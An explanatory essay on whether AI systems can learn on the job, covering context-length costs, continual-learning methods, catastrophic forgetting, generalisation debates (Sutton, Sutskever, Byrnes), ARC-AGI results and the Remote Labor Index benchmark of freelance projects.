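Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the opposite when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He said that people who use Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year. The agent reads the codebase into its context and picks up what a new engineer might take six months to learn. Patel replied that a codebase is a written memory, which most jobs don't have. Amodei answered that coding would still be a case where the context supplied everything a person had to learn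 on the job.

Both points are fair. For other jobs, the answer depends on how closely the records resemble a codebase. An accounts department has better records than a video editor, including ledgers, email and last year's working papers. But although the ledger shows that freight was charged to marketing, it doesn't show why, or whether the practice should continue after the marketing director leaves. Amodei expects a future system to study past edits, read what the audience writes and question the staff. That would capture what people can put into words. Corrections might convey some of the rest, just as a few rewritten paragraphs conveyed Patel's style.

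Amodei also replies that broadly trained models have less to learn on the job. They already know more about most subjects than any one person does. He thinks this breadth, combined with in-context learning over a million tokens, may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he expects it to get most of the way there. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats the broad training as a bad sign. Developers pay to train models on web browsers and Excel in advance, though people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. It argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things by themselves, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

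Training a model to use Excel can be a sensible way to automate a great deal of work, however unlike human learning it is, because the developer pays for the training once and every customer benefits. Broad training leaves less to learn on the job, but it can't cover the details of one client's freight, and what remains is mostly specific to the workplace. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, a founder of the start-up Engram, agrees with Patel that the bottleneck is now understanding new and changing contexts rather than raw intelligence. Her company works on this problem, so she has a commercial interest in saying so.

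### What it costs to keep everything in view

If a model could hold six months of work in its context, it might not need to change its weights. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, each day. Over 125 working days, that makes 20 million tokens, about 20 times the context length Amodei had in mind. He told Patel that nothing prevents longer contexts from working and that the remaining problems are engineering problems.

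Attention requires much more computation as the context gets longer. To read a context of $n$ tokens, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons per layer. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports Patel's view that going from 2 million tokens to a billion is economically implausible without a breakthrough in architecture. The context would be 500 times as long and would need 250,000 times as many comparisons.

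This quadratic growth in computation occurs when the model first reads the material. If the model then keeps the keys and values, the next token needs only one comparison with each earlier token, so the work for that token and the storage both grow in proportion to the length. A hypothetical model with realistic dimensions might have 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. If it stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, it needs about 0.33 megabytes per token across all layers. For each new token, attention takes about $4 \times 8{,}192 \times 80$ operations per earlier token, while the rest of the model takes about 140 billion operations regardless of length.

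| Tokens in context | Storage for keys and values | Attention work per new token, relative to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33 gigabytes | 1.9 times |
| 1 million | 328 gigabytes | 19 times |
| 20 million | 6.6 terabytes | 370 times |
| 1 billion | 328 terabytes | 19,000 times |

That storage is for a single user. Developers reduce these requirements by letting some layers attend only to nearby text or by compressing the stored keys and values, so the figures for a commercial model could be much lower.

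OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra. An agent that filled a million-token window from scratch 100 times in a working day would cost $1,000 for input alone, while the median American accountant earns about $312 in eight hours. OpenAI has separate rates for text its servers have already processed and stored, which should lower the bill. Search is cheaper still, since an agent that looked up 50,000 relevant tokens in a 20-million-token archive could read them for 50 cents.

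Longer contexts have also made models less reliable. Amodei attributes this partly to developers training models on shorter contexts than they later offer. The problem has nearly gone on one kind of task, which is finding the right one of eight very similar items in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that on a test of this between about 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%. However, finding a known item is much easier than drawing on six months of experience, so the scores show only that a model can still find material in a context that long.

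### A learner without a goal

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection than Patel. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and argues that a system can learn in normal use only if it has some way to tell whether it did the right thing. A language model learns from examples of what people said in various situations, so it predicts what a person would say but does not predict how the world will respond. If something unexpected happens after it produces an answer, nothing in the model changes. Sutton concludes that without a goal there is no right answer to learn, and that more text won't provide one.

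Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked, and will abandon a failing approach partway through a problem. He added that reinforcement learning has given models the goal of solving mathematics problems. Sutton answered that predicting on request doesn't count if the outcome doesn't then change the model. He accepted that there can be a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematical consequences can be calculated, whereas a system has to learn how the empirical world behaves.

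Sutton's claim about goals is true of pretraining but too strong for the current route in the broad sense, because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards defines success. Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained this way became better at recovering from mistakes. If an agent uploads a payment file and the bank rejects it, the agent has feedback from the world and will usually try something else. Sutton's objection does hold after the task ends, because the agent starts next month with the same weights and may repeat the mistake.

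Office work also makes it hard to learn from rewards. A tax authority may challenge a decision three years later, and a client who disliked a memo may leave without saying why. Human accountants face the same delays, but they learn a good deal from colleagues who correct their work long before any outcome is known. A developer could train a model on such corrections. Sutton would call that supervised learning, which he thinks plays no part in how animals learn. Even if he is right about animals, the method could still work for training a model to do accounting.

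Sutton also rejects the language model as a starting point. When Patel asked why learning from experience couldn't build on one, Sutton said that nothing rules it out in principle, but that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to methods that scale. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason. AlphaZero, which mastered Go without studying any human games, is a good example in his favor. But as Sutton himself says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the rules of such games are known. A program can play against itself millions of times to see what works, which isn't possible with a client's books.

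### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a narrower claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He begins with a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch, improving over a million steps because an update rule changes its weights at each step. He then imagines training a Transformer to imitate the program's moves over that whole history and freezing the Transformer's weights. The Transformer may well copy the moves of a beginner or an expert. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only the temporary values it computes while running. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless, because the only practical way to find out what a million updates lead to is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer imitating. By the same reasoning,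 a model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning that happens during that month.

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, so the dispute is about long stretches of learning. He imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the book doesn't answer, because each concept builds on others and the model has to make sense of the book again, within a fixed number of layers, each time it produces a token. He thinks notes don't help because they are just more text for the model to make sense of, whereas a human student can use her notes because her brain has changed in the meantime.

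One critic replied in the discussion below the essay that written tokens carry results from the last layers back to the first. A model could write an explanation of matrices suited to itself, and the stored keys and values for that explanation would then work much like updated weights. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this. The theorems about written steps support the critic to a degree, since they cover learning algorithms too. Byrnes grants this but considers it irrelevant to real systems. So he and the critic disagree about whether practical training would ever produce such an ability. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would at least give some evidence.

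In her first six months at a company, an accountant learns about things like freight, late invoices and the controller's habits. This seldom requires concepts that aren't already common in the training data. Byrnes himself distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and he complains that proposals for longer contexts and better notes address only the first. His argument is therefore strongest against the prospect of AI replacing people whose work leads to new concepts. It also has some force wherever a company's systems are so odd and interconnected that existing concepts don't fit them well. It doesn't rule out a scaffold that collects a model's experience and retrains the weights, though he calls that a different kind of system and doubts that it would work.

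### Changing the weights without losing what they held

Neural networks reuse the same weights for many purposes, so new training interferes with old knowledge. A toy model with two weights, both equal to 1, shows how this happens. For an old case, the model adds the two weights and correctly gets 2. A new case uses only the first weight and should give 3. Training on the new case alone raises the first weight to 3, so the old case now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both, but training won't change the second weight unless the data also includes the old case. In a large model, this interference is called catastrophic forgetting. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one example harms all of its previous knowledge.

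Developers have two common workarounds, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. They mix old material with the new, which is how the toy model would have found the better weights. Or they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small addition:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If $B$ and $A$ are only 16 numbers wide, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, and a firm could have a separate addition for each client. While in place, however, the addition can still interfere with other skills, and it may be too small to hold much. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

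Periodic retraining on user data is the one form of continual learning that companies already sell. Cursor, a programming tool, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in a single batch. The size of the batch protects the model's general skills, but Javed complains that he would have to compete with 100,000 other users over what the model learns. A firm that wants a model to learn its habits may also refuse to share its data. Eligible Astra customers, for example, can use it on terms that stop OpenAI from retaining their data, which leaves nothing to retrain on. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a likely compromise, in which new information is stored in memory files and documentation between releases, and real gains in intelligence come only with the next model.

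Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network trained for a long time loses its capacity to learn. His group published this second idea, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*. *Transformer* points out that decades of experiments in this field have used toy models far smaller than anything a company would release, so the cure is unproven in models of that size.

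Other researchers have tried to move what a language model reads straight into its weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues kept training a model on a document as it read, while attention covered only the most recent part. They had prepared the model for this during its original training. With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, it benefited from longer contexts as much as a model with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at retrieving a single detail hidden in the text, which is a serious drawback for work that involves looking up details such as invoice numbers. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA addition, with no further training. On a simple retrieval test, this worked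 almost perfectly for documents more than four times as long as the model's context window.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, is closer to Sutton's idea about speeds. Their design, Hope, updates some parts often and others rarely, so that new material need not overwrite old. Hope did better than a comparable Transformer on standard language tests, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters.

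In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers later. With the passage out of view, the model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about it before training on it, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on the passage and its own notes. With notes by GPT-4.1, a far larger model, it got 46.3%. This comes closest to what Patel wants, because the system learned something about how to teach itself. But as it studied more passages one after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

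All of these models are small by current standards, and the experiments cover only documents and short series of updates, not months of work in one job.

### Tests of learning from new material

Most benchmarks measure what a model can already do. *CL-bench* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether a model can learn from material it has not seen before, such as an invented legal code or the manual for an unfamiliar product. It has 500 sets of such material, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

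These scores understate how much the models get right, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are nearly 17 criteria per task. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve about 24% of the tasks. The strict score may still be more relevant to an employer, since a tax return that gets one rule wrong is incorrect. The scores may also be a poor guide to today's models, since GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and OpenAI's launch results for Astra don't include CL-bench.

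The test also gives the model all the material at once, so it covers only the equivalent of a first day on the job. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, argues for benchmarks that measure how much an agent improves with experience, including whether it adjusts when the facts change. The six-month comparison requires this kind of measurement. A convincing version would give an agent one client's books for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that had the same files but none of the agent's notes or updated weights.

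### Ceiling, slowdown or engineering gap

The evidence doesn't show that the Transformer architecture itself prevents learning on the job. Developers can change a model's weights at any time, but the obstacles are cost, the model's forgetting of what it learned earlier, and the lack of a good signal about what to learn. A solution that worked in full-size models might not need a different architecture.

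The remaining work on learning facts and preferences that somebody can state looks like engineering. Notes, search and longer contexts already handle part of this, and cheaper inference would help with the rest. Learning skills that come only from practice is still a research problem. Methods exist in small experiments, but no published result shows one steadily improving an office agent over months without making it worse at other things. In February 2026, Amodei guessed at roughly even odds that an AI would match Patel's six-month editor within one to three years. Patel's own estimate is several years later, and neither has measurements to support his guess.

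Patel expects a flawed early version to appear well before a system that learns as people do, because companies release improvements as soon as they have them. He also expects large effects once the problem is solved, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. A system working in a thousand accounts departments could gain more experience in a week than an accountant gets in a career, if the firms let it keep what it learned.

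## Learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar situations

Pooling experience across a thousand firms would matter less if a model could learn as much from one case as a good trainee does. Ilya Sutskever thinks current models fall far short of this. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said they "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to do well on cases that differ from those in the training data. He called the weakness fundamental. If he is right, it should show up in any job where unexpected things happen.

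### Practising for the exam

Sutskever found it confusing that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect seemed far behind. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and the two bugs can keep alternating.

Sutskever suspects that models with excellent test scores disappoint at work partly because of how developers choose training material. For pretraining, developers took all the text they could get, so they had little to choose. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to include, and Sutskever thinks they take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the public tests they want the next model to do well on. This becomes a problem if skill on those tasks carries over poorly to other work. He compares such a model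 to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

Sutskever gave no measurements, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue ideas that he declined to describe. Some evidence supports his view. When Databricks trained a model on two search tasks, the average gain on four other search tasks was about a sixth of the gain on those two. But a weak economic effect can also have causes other than poor generalisation, such as the time firms take to reorganise.

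Patel thought developers could address poor generalisation either by adding training tasks until they cover most of what people do, or by finding a method that helps models generalise more from each task. Companies are already doing the first. If that is enough, poor generalisation will make automation slower and more expensive but won't prevent it.

Sutskever thinks people have something like a robust value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known. A learner driver can tell straight away that she took a bend badly, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable rewards usually gives one score at the end. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says anything they can do is possible without them, only more slowly.

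### The words in a childhood

A person who hears or reads 25,000 words a day (an assumed figure) meets about 164 million by the age of 18, or roughly 219 million tokens. A large pretraining run can use 15 trillion:

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{2.19 \times 10^{8}} \approx 68{,}000$$

At 100,000 words a day the ratio would still be about 17,000. The gap in driving is also large. A writer for the publication Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, about 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

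The comparison with text is unfair to the models, partly because they learn far more than any 18-year-old knows, such as the case law of forty countries. A model that learned only what one teenager knows would presumably need much less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest first held in 2023, tests something like this by limiting entrants to 100 million words. On some tests of grammar and language understanding, its winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a Transformer can learn a good deal about how English works from about as many words as a child encounters, though learning a subject such as tax law still requires text that covers it.

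Children also see and touch the things that people around them talk about, and they inherit the results of evolution. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concludes that people have a better learning method. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, is less sure. He told Transformer that people may only be better at learning what is relevant in the human world, which wouldn't include, say, how a protein folds. People designed accountancy for other people to understand, so if Marblestone is right, human accountants would still have much of their advantage.

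Better training methods have closed a small part of the gap. Kim, Kotha and colleagues worked with 200 million tokens, about a childhood's worth, and got results that would normally take roughly five times as much text. A fivefold saving would still leave a ratio of about 13,000.

The number of examples a finished model needs to handle something new matters more to an employer than the amount of data used to train it. A model that used training data very inefficiently could still learn a new task quickly from its context.

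### Puzzles nobody has seen before

The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every enclosed shape takes the colour of the dot beside it. The tasks require almost no outside knowledge. The second version is harder for machines than the first, but people with no training can solve all of its tasks.

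Scores on these versions are now close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winning system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

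Some very small systems also solve a fair number of the puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, about 2,300 times smaller than GPT-3, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard after training from scratch. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks for $0.000035 each. Learning from few examples evidently doesn't require trillions of tokens when someone builds the right assumptions into the system. But neither system could read financial records, so a score on grid puzzles is weak evidence by itself of general ability.

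ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is closer to a first day in an unfamiliar office. The solver enters a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each completed level, the score depends on how many actions the AI took compared with a human reference player:

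$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, so trying everything scores close to zero. Human testers together solved all 135 environments, though each person didn't necessarily solve every one.

| 2026 | Model | Score with the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
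| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol came only three months after GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on the test. He noted that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year, which was not far off.

The foundation behind the tests had expected people to keep one advantage over AI, needing fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra, with its best memory arrangement, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is direct evidence against the broadest reading of Sutskever's claim, because it shows that a Transformer, whatever its training cost, can now learn the rules of a small new world from less experience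 than a typical person needs. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 environments. One human attempt at all of them would cost about $1,725, based on the roughly $12.78 per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its testers.

### What the model can remember between moves

Astra has two very different scores on the same set of games, depending on the harness (ARC Prize's word for the scaffold).

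| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model gets all the information it needs to play, but it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts older material when the conversation gets long. The weights are the same in both. On the games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

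TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra, using the adapter with no reasoning effort, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Those runs presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping a fuller record of earlier events. Astra seems able to work out the rules either way, but it is much worse at deciding in advance which observations it will need later. Summaries that leave out the reason for a fix cause the same problem in office work.

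The 99.9% should not be dismissed as the scaffold's achievement, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. Some other scaffolds do contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built scaffold and scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, as The Decoder reported at the launch. Chollet rules out such aids. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The current route in the broad sense includes memory, so the 99.9% is better evidence of what that route can do, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

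People have often mixed up results from the two harnesses. TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Sol had scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which retained its reasoning and summarised older context. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI titled its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

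The gap remained in December. Faisal reports 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The winning entry in that year's paper competition gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

### Has training covered the test?

All but the first of the models in the ARC-AGI-3 table came out after the test's format became public, so their developers could have trained on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder describes an independent check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar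 way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Sutskever's account also predicts this pattern. Still, a model that practises on thousands of invented games and then solves new ones has generalised to some extent, though how far remains an open question. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is progress towards generalisation, but that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and clear goals. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The next version of its benchmark, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test invention.

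A high score also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, the blogger Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, was smarter than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He still used Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. One user's impression is weak evidence, but it is the kind of mismatch between scores and usefulness that Sutskever was trying to explain.

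### Does predicting text produce a model of the world?

One possible reason for poor generalisation is that a text predictor learns how people write about things without learning how the things work. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of an action. Yann LeCun has proposed an alternative to language models that would build a world model directly by predicting abstract states.

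Two older experiments shaped this dispute. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The network's internal activity nevertheless represented the state of the board. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions through New York until their predictions were almost perfect. But the street map implied by those predictions contained impossible routes, and the models coped badly with detours. The evidence is mixed, according to Transformer. Predicting text can produce a world model, but a good prediction score doesn't prove that it has. An accounts system could have the same fault, handling every routine invoice correctly but making mistakes when a client is taken over halfway through the year.

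Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that no amount of scale will help. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, where each step follows learned probabilities and nothing distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. In their view, larger models refine the probabilities but still generate text by the same kind of process.

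The argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises support. The probabilities depend on everything in the context, and the description doesn't specify how the model calculates them. A network that works out the position of every Othello piece before choosing a move also fits the description. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger point about what text leaves out. An interview transcript doesn't record tone of voice, so a model that reads it may miss sarcasm or fear that would be obvious to someone in the room. That would matter to an auditor, but it is a limit on the input, like a missing invoice, and a recording would supply at least some of what is missing.

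The ARC-AGI-3 games provide newer evidence, because a solver has to predict what its actions will do. Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a shorthand it invented for the game. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a tool that executes code. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the patrols, then used another to check its predictions against what it saw. This is a world model by any ordinary definition, although part of it is in code and notes rather than in the weights. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that tools make such systems more convincing but not more knowledgeable, which is hard to reconcile with Astra using code to check its own predictions. But the maze is small and behaves the same way every time, so it is easier to model than a client's finance department, which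 is larger and less predictable.

### How much of the work is new?

If almost everything in a job has happened before, poor generalisation costs little. Statistics offers a simple way to estimate how much is new, which I. J. Good developed from wartime work by Alan Turing. Sort $n$ past cases into kinds and count the kinds that came up exactly once, $N_1$. The chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is about

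$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose an accounts department handled 6,000 items last year, and 120 kinds of item came up only once. About 2% of next year's items will then be of new kinds, or ten in a month of 500. If an AI system gets 99% of the familiar items and half of the new ones right, it will make about ten errors a month, half of them on new items. Raising its accuracy on familiar items to 99.9% would cut the total only to about five and a half.

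Training on records from many firms can reduce the remaining errors, because those records will include much of what is new to any one firm. If nine in ten of the new items had already come up elsewhere, and the system handled those as well as any familiar item, it would make about one error a month. Waymo shows that this approach can work. After all those miles, its cars drive themselves, though one occasionally drives in circles for no clear reason. But firms may refuse to share their records, and the training data would need constant updating because tax rules change every year.

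OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring sounds more repetitive, so the gap may reflect how well training covered each kind of task, but OpenAI did not sort the tasks by familiarity, and the coding may just be harder. Success on tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, so low success rates can improve.

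The estimate of new cases also depends, in practice, on how finely the learner sorts them. An accountant who understands why one lease counted as a purchase will treat next year's equipment contract as the same kind of case, but the second contract would be new to a model that had learned only the wording of the first. A system that generalises better therefore meets fewer unfamiliar cases in the same job. It is also more likely to recognise the ones that remain, and can then ask before it posts the entry.

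## How current systems do on commissioned professional work

If a system forgets details, leaves errors uncorrected or struggles with unfamiliar cases, those problems should show up in work that a client would pay for. Researchers have tested this by giving AI agents projects that professionals had already finished and having evaluators compare the results. On the hardest of these tests, the best score rose from close to zero in October 2025 to about 41% a year later.

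### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name (RLI), built by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. The test consists of 240 projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to the test's official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers drew on 358 freelancers and started with 550 projects. They dropped any that were incomplete, impossible to reproduce or below professional quality.

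The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were very large. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another, a company, supplied a voice recording and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement to go with it. The test includes little work that resembles bookkeeping, and it leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with the client, and projects whose results take months to judge.

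An agent gets the client's brief and files and returns one deliverable. Three human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but this is little evidence that the grading is reliable. Almost all the early deliverables failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. In November 2026, Epoch AI's review page, *Remote Labor Index*, still listed the test's grade as "Not enough info".

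| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports from July give Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead of the official 15.8%. The figures differ because evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when access restrictions interrupted their work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The scores correspond to 35 passes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so about three of the remaining 22 projects must have passed.

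The November figure comes from *Gaat AI het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that cites the leaderboard of 10 November. It's less certain than the July figure, which Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety both published directly. But Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* also singles out a large gain on the RLI among Anthropic's own results for the model. The next best agents on the November list were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. Opus 5.5 and Astra are only one project apart, which could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead, since the sampling error on its score is about six percentage points either way.

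The Center for AI Safety claims that the success rate doubles every three months. This was true over the past year, when the rate doubled about four times, from 2.5% to 41.3%. It can double only once more before it passes 100%, so the trend has to end soon. The same results look less dramatic as a failure rate, which fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a drop of less than half. The failure rate matters more for full replacement, because a human has to deal with whatever the system gets wrong.

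### How much came from the model

The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that they also had only one hour in total and little relevant software. The researchers running the tests later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. Even with these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 passed only 3.75% of projects. The newer model and better setup together raised the best score by three projects.

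Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup for the July results. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a specialised AI chip if the project needed one, and a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that programmers use daily, with a tool added for clicking and typing in graphical programs. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for more work until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

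Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in this setup, twice what Opus 4.6 had scored in an older one. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is easier to interpret because the scaffold was the same. Most of it probably came from the model, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped. The Center for AI Safety finds that the reviewing agent lets extra spending improve the work, but it has not yet published a study of how much.

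Welingelichte Kringen doesn't specify whether the setup changed between July and the jump to 41.3%. Other tests suggest the model improved a great deal at this kind of work. According to Zvi, Fable 5.2 scored 75% without tools on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, while the best earlier Claude model scored 49%. But on OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer, the share of tasks completed in full rose only from 53% to 55%. If these tests are a fair guide, the jump came more from better 3D and visual work than from better handling of software.

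Running the same model in the old and new setups would isolate the scaffold's contribution, but the July leaderboard contains no such pair. The rise counts as progress for the current route either way, but how much of it came from the scaffold matters for a forecast, because developers can't repeat any gain from removing a one-hour time limit.

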